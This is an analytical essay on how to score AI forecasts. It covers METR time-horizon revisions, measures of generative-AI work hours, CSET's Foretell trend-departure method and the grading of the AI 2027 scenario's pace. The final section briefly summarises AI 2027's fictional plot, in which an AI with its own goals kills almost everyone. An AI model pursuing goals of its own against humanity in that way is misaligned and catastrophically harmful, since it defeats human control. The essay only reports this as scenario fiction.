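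If the horizon turns out to be 16 hours and then 64, the first forecaster gave half of the probability to that path and half to a path two doublings too low on both dates. The second path is at a distance of √(2² + 2²), or 2.83, so the average distance is 1.41. Two random draws from this forecast are also 1.41 apart on average. The energy score subtracts half of that, which gives 1.41 − 0.71, or about 0.71. The second forecaster's four paths are at distances of 0, 2, 2 and 2.83, with an average of 1.71, and the score is 1.71 − 0.85, or about 0.85.

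| Actual path (June, December) | CRPS summed over both dates, either forecaster | Energy score, "a lead lasts" | Energy score, "no link" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 64 hours | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 4 hours, 16 hours | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 16 hours, 16 hours | 1.00 | 1.29 | 0.85 |
| 4 hours, 64 hours | 1.00 | 1.29 | 0.85 |

Scoring each date separately always produces a tie. The energy score favours the first forecaster if leads last. If all four paths are equally likely, the second forecaster does better, averaging 0.85 to the first's 1.00. But one trend produces only one path, and a gap of 0.15 doublings on one path could easily be luck. Telling the two forecasters apart would take many trends that do not all depend on the same AI models. Organisers would also have to collect whole paths, for instance by asking each forecaster for a set of possible futures with probabilities.

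### Why the published number moves

Any of these scores can change if the outcome is revised. METR replaced its original test, Time Horizon 1.0, with version 1.1 in January 2026. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the change, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimate of the growth rate rose sharply from a doubling every 7 months. In announcing version 1.1, METR (2026) noted that the update had shown the importance of defining which tasks the horizon is meant to cover. A new mix of tasks changes both the quantity people are forecasting and the precision of the estimate.

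Statistical choices also affect the measured horizons. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 hours 30 minutes in February 2026. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and two days later Cotra gave the figure as about 12 hours. Later that month, a note on modelling assumptions by METR (2026) suggested that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, though anything from no change to a 50% increase was plausible. Raising the Mythos Preview figure by 20% would give 3.7 hours, which is above the expert panel's median, without any new model.

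The logarithmic scale for time horizons is itself open to question. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Counting errors in doublings is still a fair way to grade forecasts of METR's number, but equal numbers of doublings do not represent equal progress in AI.

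A benchmark is saturated when models solve nearly all of it, and its scores then no longer show how much better the newest models are. METR's test had only 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than 8 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not set an upper limit on what the model could do.

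Longer tasks raise the limit but take a lot of skilled work to calibrate. Timing three experts on each of 20 tasks that take 40 hours would require 2,400 hours. Most human times in the test behind METR's November figures are estimates, according to Faisal. METR also added some tasks that require judgment, where no program can check the answer. In one, models designed AI tests and METR's staff graded the designs. The best recent result was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Such grades show improvement but cannot be converted into hours. METR's Matt Putz called such tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

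The horizon may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Faisal cites the investor Ramez Naam, who analyzed internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam put the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, and found that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher. Someone could therefore forecast METR's number perfectly and still be badly wrong about how much work AI can do.

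Some scores never appear. METR's list in May had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models. The RE-Bench question in the AI Digest survey covered seven tasks, but the winning score came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of them. Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. When testers skip the strongest model, a forecaster who correctly predicted its abilities will seem too optimistic.

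The error bars on a published horizon can be wider than the change people are trying to predict. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, given earlier, spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the pace METR reported in November. ErnestScribbler found that the intervals should be 14% wider to include the uncertainty in human times. If a question will resolve by METR's best estimate, a forecaster should give a wider range than they would for the model's true ability, because the range must also cover METR's error.

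### What the question can settle in advance

Careful wording can prevent many of these disputes. The expert panel's question could read, "What is the longest 80% time horizon, as a point estimate on Time Horizon 1.1, that METR will show on 31 January 2027 for a model released by 31 December 2026?" METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, so the extra month allows the result to include models released in late December.

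The date chosen for reading the figure also determines which revisions count. After publishing its analysis of the survey, Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. OSWorld's maintainers had also changed most of the tasks in July 2025, midway through the forecast period. If forecasters know the choice beforehand, they can be scored on either the first published figure, which gives a quick and final result, or a later one, which allows time to correct mistakes.

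Choosing a version of the test is harder. Tying the question to version 1.1 keeps the measured quantity the same, but METR may stop running new models on that version, and its readings are unreliable above 16 hours. Accepting whatever version is current avoids both problems but lets METR change what the question measures. A compromise is to allow a new version only if METR tests several older models on both versions, so that the question writer can adjust for the difference. If METR does not, the question is annulled.

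The rules can also score a result that METR reports only as "more than 16 hours". The CRPS adds up Brier scores for every threshold, so a scorer can leave out those above 16 hours. Forecasters still have no reason to misreport their beliefs, as long as the organiser sets the limit beforehand. However, the score no longer distinguishes someone who expected 20 hours from someone who expected 200.

For benchmark scores, the rules should also specify who runs the test and how many attempts count. AI Digest accepted only first attempts on SWE-bench Verified, so it excluded o3's reported 71.7%, which it described as the best of five tries. For FrontierMath, the 24% that respondents saw came from OpenAI's testing, but the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was 18.7%. Comparing 24% with 40.7% therefore understates the progress since o3.

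Other changes are hard to foresee. One survey question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high". OpenAI then replaced its rating system in April 2025. AI Digest said that the question would have to resolve as ambiguous, but Epoch AI's final results list it as "yes". The median forecast of 30% would receive a Brier score of 0.49 if the question resolved as "yes" and no score if it resolved as ambiguous.

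## Forecasts of how far AI spreads through work

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel forecasts what AI will be able to do and how much people will use it. In 2025, the median expert expected generative AI, which produces text, images or code, to assist 18% of US work hours by the end of 2030 (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

### The question and its baseline

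Panelists forecast the percentage of US work hours that "will be estimated as assisted by generative AI" at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The estimate is to come from a future edition of a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study based on the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. If no new edition appears, the Institute will use a similar study, and if no acceptable study exists, the panel will estimate the figure itself. If a study gives a range, the Institute will use the midpoint.

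The median expert forecast 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 9% or less, and another quarter said 30% or more. The median member of the public said 10%.

The panelists saw a baseline of 2.0% for September 2024, but the report on their forecasts mostly uses 4.1% for November 2024. Both figures are midpoints of ranges from the same survey programme. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in the first version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, estimated from an August 2024 survey that AI assisted 0.5–3.5% of work hours. A later version gave a range of 1.6–6.6% for November 2024.

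The first estimate for August 2024 was 2%, and the revised estimate for November is 4.1%, but AI use probably did not double in three months. The share of workers who had used AI for their job in the past week was 24.2% for August 2024 in the first version and is 28.2% for the same quarter in the current data, which suggests that revisions explain part of the gap. The 4.1% estimate is the better baseline for measuring growth, because the later figures continue that series.

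The question mixed two versions of the study. Its background text gave a range of 1.3 to 5.4%, from a June 2025 version, and described the 2.0% baseline as the average of that range, but the average is about 3.4%.

The growth implied by the forecast depends on the baseline. Reaching 18% requires ninefold growth from 2% but only 4.4-fold growth from 4.1%. The median forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 looked like a doubling to the panelists, yet it was slightly below the revised figure for a year earlier. If the panelists reasoned in multiples, as some respondents to the AI Digest survey seem to have done with revenue, they would have forecast 37% for 2030 by applying the same ninefold growth to a baseline of 4.1%.

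### What counts as an assisted hour

Bick, Blandin and Deming's data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* measures only the time people spend actively using AI, according to its notes. Workers who used AI for their job in the past week report whether they did so on one workday, several or all of them. They also report whether they used it for less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours on those days. The researchers calculate the minimum and maximum hours consistent with these answers and publish the midpoint. Someone who works five eight-hour days and uses AI for one to four hours on each has between 5 and 20 assisted hours, or 12.5 to 50% of their work week, with a midpoint of 31%.

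One panelist asked whether a five-hour brief that AI turns into a 30-minute job counts as half an hour of assisted work or five hours. Under the survey's definition it counts as half an hour, so the indicator can fall as AI improves. A lawyer who spends two hours getting a draft from a weak model adds four times as many assisted hours as one who gets it from a better model in 30 minutes. If AI does the whole job without an employee, it adds no assisted hours.

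The same survey gives a rough idea of how much the definition matters today, because respondents also estimate how many extra hours they would have needed without AI. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, puts assisted hours at 6.3% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026 and hours saved at 2.2%. So for every 100 hours worked, people used AI for 6.3 and would have needed another 2.2 without it. If all the savings came from the assisted work, that work would have taken 8.5 of 102.2 hours without AI, or 8.3%, which is still close to 6.3%. But if every assisted hour replaced ten ordinary ones, as with the brief, the same 6.3% would correspond to about 40% of the hours needed without AI.

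### Surveys and company records

Other measures of adoption count people or firms and give much larger numbers. Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared three surveys from the end of 2025. A Census Bureau survey found that about 18% of firms had adopted AI, while the Real-Time Population Survey found that about 41% of workers used generative AI for work. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the third survey, of business executives, implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Large firms employ many people, so a minority of firms can account for most workers, but the survey questions also differed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which tracks many such surveys, also includes a figure that covers use in private life as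 well as at work.

| What the survey counts | Latest figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that have adopted AI | about 18% | End of 2025 |
| Labour force at firms that have adopted AI | 78% | End of 2025 |
| Adults who use generative AI at work or in private life | 62% | May 2026 |
| Employed adults who used it for work in the past week | 39.2% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Work hours spent actively using it | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026 |
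| Work hours saved by using it | 2.2% | Second quarter of 2026 |

Only the figure for hours spent actively using AI answers the panel's question. Substituting a "similar study" could change the answer, because even surveys of the same thing give different results. In November 2026 the Stanford lab noted that two surveys showed use at work still rising towards 50% of workers, while a third showed it falling. It also warned that people may not think to report AI built into other software, such as autocomplete.

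AI companies can measure use from their chat logs without relying on anyone's memory. But the logs do not cover people who never use the product or record how many hours anyone works, so they cannot give a percentage of US work hours. They can show which tasks people bring to AI, though the results differ between companies. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared their worker survey with published data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. The correlation in how use was spread across tasks was below 0.4 for every pair of the four sources.

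Much of the disagreement seems to come from sorting conversations into tasks without knowing the user's job. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose official task lists include it. Most people edit as part of another task, such as preparing a report. The ten most common tasks made up 46 to 61% of use in the chat logs and 22% in the survey.

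From August 2025 to May 2026, the survey found AI use to be "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers used it in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% used it in only one out of six. The 39.2% of employed adults who used AI in a given week spent about 16% of their working time on it, assuming they worked average hours. If every worker used AI every week for that same share of their time, the national figure would still be only 16%. Reaching the median expert's forecast of 18% would therefore require people to use AI for more of their working time.

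### The S-curve and its ceiling

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow while few people use the technology, speeds up as it catches on, and slows again when most of those who have a use for it already have it. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + ((K − A₀)/A₀) e^(−rt))

Here A(t) is the level of use after t years, A₀ is the starting level, r sets the speed of growth and K is the ceiling that use approaches. Use grows at a proportional rate of r(1 − A/K). While A is far below K, the bracket is close to 1, so the ceiling has almost no effect on growth.

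Suppose two forecasters agree that AI assists 4% of work hours in 2026 and that r is 0.8 a year, but one expects a ceiling of 30% and the other expects 90%.

| Year | Ceiling of 30% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 2027 | 7.7% | 8.4% |
| 2028 | 13.0% | 16.9% |
| 2029 | 18.9% | 30.5% |
| 2030 | 23.7% | 48.0% |

If the lower ceiling is right and both forecasts are single values, the forecaster who assumed the higher ceiling receives a CRPS penalty of less than one percentage point in 2027 and 24 points in 2030. The 2027 score is correct, but it is very little evidence of who understands where AI use is heading.

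Survey errors and revisions can easily hide a gap that small. Suppose the survey's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Someone who thought the two ceilings equally likely would then be less than 60% confident in the lower one after seeing a reading of 7.7% in 2027. Revisions have already changed the late-2024 estimate by about as much as the gap between the two curves. Estimates for smaller groups fluctuate more. For example, the figure for computer and mathematical occupations fell from 11.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 9.7% in the fourth, then rose to 15.1% by the second quarter of 2026.

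Even perfect data for 2027 would not show which ceiling is right, because nobody knows r in advance. A curve with a ceiling of 90% and an r of 0.7 also passes through 7.7% in 2027, but it reaches 39% in 2030. The ceiling starts to become visible in the data only when growth slows. A logistic curve gains the most percentage points per year at half its ceiling, which the lower curve in the table reaches after about 2.3 years and the higher one after about 3.8.

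The real series leaves the same uncertainty. Assisted hours rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If they rose by the same number of percentage points each year, they would reach about 8.5% at the end of 2027 and 13% at the end of 2030. If they grew by the same proportion each year, they would reach about 9.7% and 23%. Both paths exceed the experts' median for 2027, but only the proportional one exceeds their median for 2030.

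Evidence from outside the series could help locate the ceiling, and the panelists used some. Those with low forecasts pointed to bartenders and plumbers, who have little need for generative AI. Others replied that construction workers could use it for safety checks and planning. One panelist cited research estimating that software built on language models could speed up between 47 and 56% of work tasks. But such estimates are an uncertain guide to actual use. Bick and colleagues found that scores for each occupation's exposure to AI explained between 5 and 53% of the variation in adoption, depending on the score. Clerical workers used AI less than their scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. The ceiling can also rise as models improve, but the formula keeps it fixed.

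### From invention to diffusion

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate four things that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the social process through which adoption grows, and for a disruptive technology it may require firms to reorganise, and laws and customs to change. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around it, which took decades.

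In these terms, METR's time horizon tracks invention and the number of assisted hours tracks adoption. Adoption figures over time show how much use has grown, which is part of diffusion, but not whether organisations have changed how they work. An insurer whose staff all polish emails with a chatbot could report more assisted hours than one that has rebuilt its claims process around AI. The hours also don't show whether people still make the decisions. Adoption can also look faster or slower depending on the unit. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, when it assisted at most 3.5% of work hours.

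Usage may be an early sign of impact because people tend to keep using tools that help them. In 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated impact from usage by multiplying the share of work hours assisted by AI by 25%, the median productivity gain in five randomised studies. With 6.3% of hours assisted in 2026, the same calculation gives a gain of about 1.6%, not far from the 2.2% of hours that workers say they save. The researchers warned that gains in small studies may not carry over to the whole economy.

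Spending may be an even better sign, since a firm that keeps paying for AI presumably benefits from it. The Stanford lab suggests that firms' use of AI in production, and what they pay for it, could indicate its value more reliably than individuals' reports, though obstacles to adoption weaken the signal. Revenue also covers AI agents that work unattended, which assisted hours leave out. This may be one reason the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew 4.8-fold in 2025 while assisted hours have been growing by about a third a year. But revenue also includes foreign customers, private subscriptions and unsuccessful trials, so the gap between the two growth rates does not measure how much work AI is doing alone.

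Benefits can grow more slowly than use. According to the FRED Blog's figures, AI-assisted hours rose from 4.1% to 6.3% of work hours, while hours saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% over roughly the same period. Workers reported saving about 23 minutes per hour of AI use at the start and about 21 minutes at the end.

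## Foretell and departures from past trends

Anyone can extrapolate the recent growth in assisted work hours without knowing much about AI. Foretell, a crowd-forecasting pilot, was meant to test whether people could predict when such measures would depart from past trends. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) launched it in June 2020 to study how technology and US security might change by 2025. By October it had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students.

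### From scenarios to metrics

CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) describes three levels. A scenario is a picture of the world three to seven years ahead. A predictor is a trend that would point towards a scenario, such as rising tension between the United States and China. A metric is something forecasters can predict and check within 3 to 18 months, such as the value of goods the two countries trade. No single metric captures a predictor, so the team wanted several for each.

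Aiken and Page (2020), in *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*, built their scenarios by varying US–China tensions and the fortunes of the AI industry:

- **Domestic & Securitized:** Tensions rise, the world economy stays weak, and defence funding for AI grows as private money dries up.
- **Virtually Integrated:** Tensions ease, the AI industry booms, and technology companies hire remote workers around the world.
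- **Tense Economic-Security Balance:** Tensions rise while the AI industry booms, and security policy clashes with the industry's appetite for free trade and foreign talent.

They left out a world with low tensions and a weak AI industry, which the team considered unlikely after consulting experts.

### Measuring a departure

The method compares each forecast with a projection of the metric's past values. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, made their projections with exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight than old ones. For a yearly series, the method updates two estimates whenever a new value arrives:

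level = α × new value + (1 − α) × previous projection

slope = β × change in level + (1 − β) × previous slope

The projection h years ahead is the level plus h times the slope. The settings α and β lie between 0 and 1 and control how quickly the estimates react to new data. Monthly or quarterly series also need a seasonal term.

US–China trade was projected to reach $669 billion in 2019, but it was $560 billion. If α were 0.5, the new level would be halfway between the two, at about $615 billion. If the slope were $20 billion a year, the projection for 2020 would be about $635 billion. The method treats part of the 2019 fall as temporary, so it projects a recovery.

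The next step is to ask the crowd for a forecast and measure its distance from the projection. Trade in billions of dollars and visas in percentages need a common scale, so the team divided by the size of the projection's 95% confidence interval, the range in which the past trend suggests the value should fall:

Trend departure = (value − projection) / size of the 95% confidence interval

The same formula applies to the actual value once it is known. For trade in 2020, the interval was $151 billion.

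| US–China trade in 2020 | Value | Trend departure |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | $635 billion | 0 |
| Crowd's forecast | $510 billion | −0.8 |
| Actual value | $560 billion | −0.5 |

The crowd's error is 0.3, the gap between the departure it forecast and the actual one. The projection's error is 0.5, so the crowd did better.

Dividing by the interval makes the same gap a larger departure in a steady series than in an erratic one. Trade in 2019 was $109 billion below its projection, a departure of 1.5 because the interval was only $71 billion. In October 2020 the crowd expected trade in 2021 to be $142 billion below its projection. That gap is larger in dollars, but the 2019 shock had widened the interval to $156 billion, so the departure was only 0.9.

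### Combining the metrics

Page and colleagues scored each scenario by averaging its predictors' departures from past trends, counting a move in the predicted direction as positive. For US–China tensions, the departures were 0.9 for falling trade, 1.1 for fewer extraordinary-ability visas going to Chinese nationals, 0.5 for unfavourable American views of China and 0 for Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. The average was 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and the incursions a tenth would have raised it to 0.8.

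| Predictor | Crowd's trend departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tensions | 0.6 | Up | Down | Up |
| US defence spending on AI research | 0.2 | Up | Down | Up |
| Commercial investment in AI research | 0.2 | Down | Up | Up |
| Migration of skilled workers | −0.3 | Down | Up | Not used |
| Remote technology work | 5.2 | Flat or down | Up | Not used |

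Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely. They gave most weight to tensions and defence spending. They did not combine the predictors into a single number for each scenario, because they thought doing so would magnify errors in choosing and weighting the predictors.

A simple average would have reversed their conclusion. If a departure counts as positive when it matches a scenario and negative when it contradicts it, Virtually Integrated scores 0.9, Tense Economic-Security Balance 0.3 and Domestic & Securitized −0.9. Nearly all of Virtually Integrated's lead comes from remote work, which had soared during the pandemic. Which scenario looked most likely therefore depended both on the crowd's forecasts and on how much one thought a boom in remote work revealed about the world of 2025.

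### The test on 16 metrics

After 16 of Foretell's metric questions had resolved, CSET compared the crowd's forecasts with the projections. The crowd's average error was 0.28 and the projections' was 0.54. The crowd was closer on nine metrics and the projection on two. The other five were ties, with errors that differed by less than 0.1.

| Metric | Forecast departure | Actual departure |
|---|---|---|
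| Remote software engineering jobs | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Extraordinary-ability visas for Chinese nationals | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| American unfavourable views of China | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Negative news coverage of facial recognition | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| New funding for private technology companies | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Revenue of the largest technology companies | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A second version of the analysis, on CSET's website, is less favourable to the crowd. It gives average errors of 0.34 and 0.56, with eight wins for the crowd, three losses and five ties. The versions differ on US defence spending on AI contracts, which was above the projection in the first version, as the crowd had expected, but below it in the second. The second version is probably right, since the crowd had expected $441 million of contracts in the second half of 2020 and the actual figure was $302.8 million.

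The analysis counted a departure below 0.3 as no departure, one from 0.3 to 1 as moderate, and one above 1 as large. CSET acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary. Twelve metrics departed from their trends by at least 0.3, and in the first version the crowd got the direction right for eight of them. It chose the right category, including direction, for 11 of the 16 metrics. Always forecasting "no departure" would have been right for four.

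Eight of the 12 departures were downward, so someone who said "below trend" every time would have done as well as the crowd on direction, which makes the crowd's result less impressive. If defence contracts also fell below their projection, that person would have been right nine times and the crowd seven. Few people would have guessed this way in an ordinary year, but it was reasonable during a pandemic.

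The pandemic also helped the crowd in the comparison of average errors, because forecasters could read the news while the projections used only each metric's past values. Remote software jobs alone account for about a third of the crowd's lead. The comparison therefore shows that people can adjust a trend for a shock they already know about, but it is much weaker evidence that they can predict a change of direction.

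CSET warned that the sample was small and that the forecasts covered periods of different lengths. Some questions also stayed open during the forecast period, so forecasters might have seen part of the answer. For the questions where this risk seemed highest, the team recalculated the crowd's forecast from an earlier date and found no material difference in any case it checked. It planned to close later questions before the forecast period began.

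Later forecasts of trade were less successful. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will total U.S. trade volume with China be in 2022?* (2021), the crowd gave a 56% chance to a value between $525 billion and $650 billion. The actual value was in the next range up, $650 billion to $775 billion, which the crowd had given a 30% chance. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the trade-to-GDP ratio for China be* (2020), a question about the first half of 2021, the range the crowd thought most likely was again one below the correct range. Forecasters had correctly expected trade to fall below its trend in 2020, but they seem to have underestimated the recovery.

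### Skill relative to a line

A projection does for trends what the "no change" baseline did for nuclear proliferation. One common way to express a forecaster's advantage over it is

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's error / projection's error)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a copy of the projection has a skill of 0, and a forecast with a larger error than the projection has negative skill. For trade in 2020, the crowd's skill was 1 − 50/75, or 0.33. Across the 16 metrics, it was 0.48 in the first version of the analysis and 0.39 in the second.

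This score isolates judgment about change, but it gives no credit for correctly predicting that a trend will continue. Suppose someone expects AI's time horizon to keep doubling every few months, and it does. If the projection also assumed steady doubling, that person's skill is zero, even though they foresaw an enormous change in what AI can do. Trend departure measures how surprising a change is compared with the past, which is different from how important it is.

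Foretell's forecasters could spread their probability over several ranges, but the test used only the crowd's mean, so it did not account for how confident the crowd was. Page and colleagues planned to study the full distributions, which the CRPS could have scored.

### When another projection reverses the verdict

A skill score depends on which projection the forecaster has to beat. Trade in 2020 was almost the same as in 2019, so the simplest projection, "same as last year", would have been nearly perfect. That projection is also a form of exponential smoothing, with α set to 1 and the slope set to zero.

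| Projection for 2020 | Value | Projection's error | Crowd's error | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing with a trend | $635 billion | $75 billion | $50 billion | Crowd |
| Same as 2019 | $560 billion | about $0 | $50 billion | Projection |

Under the first projection, the crowd correctly predicted that trade would fall below trend but overestimated how far. Under the second, trade stayed close to trend and the crowd wrongly predicted a departure. The forecast and the outcome are the same in both cases. Both projections are reasonable, since trade had grown for years but had just fallen by 15%.

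Even the team's own projection changed enough to affect the comparison. In October 2020, Page and colleagues projected about $622 billion for that year, while the crowd forecast $491 billion. On those figures, the projection was off by $62 billion and the crowd by $69 billion, which would probably have counted as a tie.

Page and colleagues argued that big departures should not be sensitive to technical choices like these. That is plausible for remote work, where most projections from earlier data would have missed the jump. But 10 of the 12 departures in the test were moderate, and for those the choice of projection can determine who scores better.

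For AI, the most important choice may be whether to project the past trend as a straight line or as steady doubling. Suppose a time horizon has gone from 1 hour to 2, 4 and then 8. Adding another 4 hours gives 12, while another doubling gives 16. A forecaster who says 13 when the answer is 15 beats the straight line but loses to the doubling. Foretell used a version of exponential smoothing that adds a slope, so on a series that keeps doubling, people could earn credit just by recognising the pattern. Organisers can avoid this by projecting the logarithm of the series, and they should announce the choice before anyone forecasts.

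### Issue decomposition

Foretell's next experiment applied the crowd's forecasts to a disagreement between experts. CSET interviewed and surveyed 17 people about the future relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley, then split them into those who expected it to improve and those who did not. Both groups and nearly 400 Foretell forecasters predicted metrics related to the question. Those who expected improvement forecast that the largest technology companies would have higher revenue and more defence contracts than the other group did, and the crowd agreed with the other group on both metrics.

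However, some of the disagreement was about what the metrics meant, and a perfect forecast of company revenue could not have settled that part. Nearly half of those who expected improvement thought a stronger US technology sector would help the relationship, while nobody in the other group did.

Foretell later became INFER, run from the University of Maryland, and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by the research organisation RAND. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes the method that developed from Foretell's. Analysts start with a strategic issue and list its drivers, the forces that directly influence it. They divide complicated drivers into sub-drivers and look for signals, which are metrics or events that show how each one is changing. The forecast questions are about these signals. If the issue is the future of US–China relations, trade could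 be a driver, export restrictions a sub-driver, and a new ban on a particular type of chip a signal.

Signals can be single events with no past trend, so the method covers more than trend departure does, but its forecasts lack a common scale. Analysts must recombine the forecasts, a step the Initiative calls recomposition. The result can be a dashboard, a written summary or an index, and experts advise on how the forecasts interact.

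The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since ended, scored 298 of the 409 published questions listed in its archive. RAND and Metaculus have continued the approach in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Anca Agachi, Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen and Molly Hickman. They choose questions by how informative the answers would be to decision-makers, and they revise the scenarios when an answer contradicts an important assumption.

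### Which 2025 arrived?

Nobody appears to have published a check of which of Foretell's three scenarios came closest to what happened. The 16-metric test covered only the last step, comparing the crowd's forecasts with the metrics. Nobody could judge until 2025 whether the metrics pointed to the right scenario.

On a rough reading, the evidence favours the Tense Economic-Security Balance scenario. JIIA's *Economic Security* (2026), a chapter from a Japanese research institute, describes how China tightened export controls on rare earths in 2025 and won concessions from the United States, including a pause in planned tariff increases. USAFacts' *What is the value of US trade with China?* reports that the US trade deficit with China fell from $264.7 billion in 2024 to $167.6 billion in 2025. The leading AI companies' revenue grew much faster than most forecasters had expected. Of the three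 scenarios, only this one combines high tensions with a booming AI industry, and Page and colleagues had considered it one of the two most likely.

Individual metrics could have misled someone partway through the forecast period. Trade had recovered to more than $650 billion by 2022, which on its own pointed towards Virtually Integrated. The scenarios also included many details beyond their two main variables. Tense Economic-Security Balance included conflicts in the South China Sea, a technology industry that resisted security restrictions, and a partisan split over privacy. Aiken and Page set no rule for how many of these details had to come true. They listed eight predictors for the scenario but had no metric for three of them, including growing disputes over skilled migration and supply chains, and asked readers to suggest some.

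## Grading the pace of the AI 2027 scenario

Foretell's scenarios described the world of 2025 but not the path to it, so nobody could check in 2022 whether events were on pace. A scenario with dated steps allows that check. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario of this kind about AI, and members of the team have since graded it publicly.

### A story with numbers in it

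The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. In March 2027 its AI can do the job of the best human programmers, and by December it is much better than the best humans at every mental task. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and in 2030 an AI with its own goals kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down long enough to build AI it can control.

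AI 2027 gives most of its numbers in footnotes and a side panel. It predicted that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld and 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. By early 2026, it expected them to reach 80% on OSWorld, 85% on Cybench and 1.3 on RE-Bench. Epoch AI's results for the end of 2025 were a little lower than all three early 2026 forecasts.

The team did not expect events to follow every step of the scenario. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. For the big questions, such as when AI would automate research, they tried to choose the most likely answer. Many details were individually unlikely. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20% to the goals the AI develops in the story.

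Choosing the most likely event at every step would also have produced an unlikely story. Lifland's example is a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any single month, so a writer working month by month would always leave it out. But the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. When many such events are possible, some will almost certainly happen, and Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more of them.

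### From a score to a speed

The authors grade the scenario with a pace multiplier, which measures how fast reality is moving along the predicted path. A value of 1 means exactly on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast. For a metric that rises in a straight line, the simplest calculation is

Pace = actual change since the start / change predicted by the same date

*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the best actual score was 74.5%. The gain was 2.5 points rather than the predicted 13, so progress was about 0.19 times the predicted pace.

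That result depends heavily on the starting value. When the scenario came out, the best score on the benchmark's public leaderboard was about 65%, because the leaderboard left out results that developers got by running a model many times and picking the best attempt. Starting from 65%, the score rose 9.5 of the predicted 20 points, a pace of 0.48.

For a metric that grows by doubling, the pace also depends on the scale used to measure growth. Suppose the scenario has revenue going from $1 billion to $16 billion in a year, and it actually reaches $4 billion. That is 3/15 of the predicted growth in dollars, a pace of 0.2, but two of the four predicted doublings, a pace of 0.5. Doublings are better here because a company following the scenario's path at half speed would be at $4 billion after a year.

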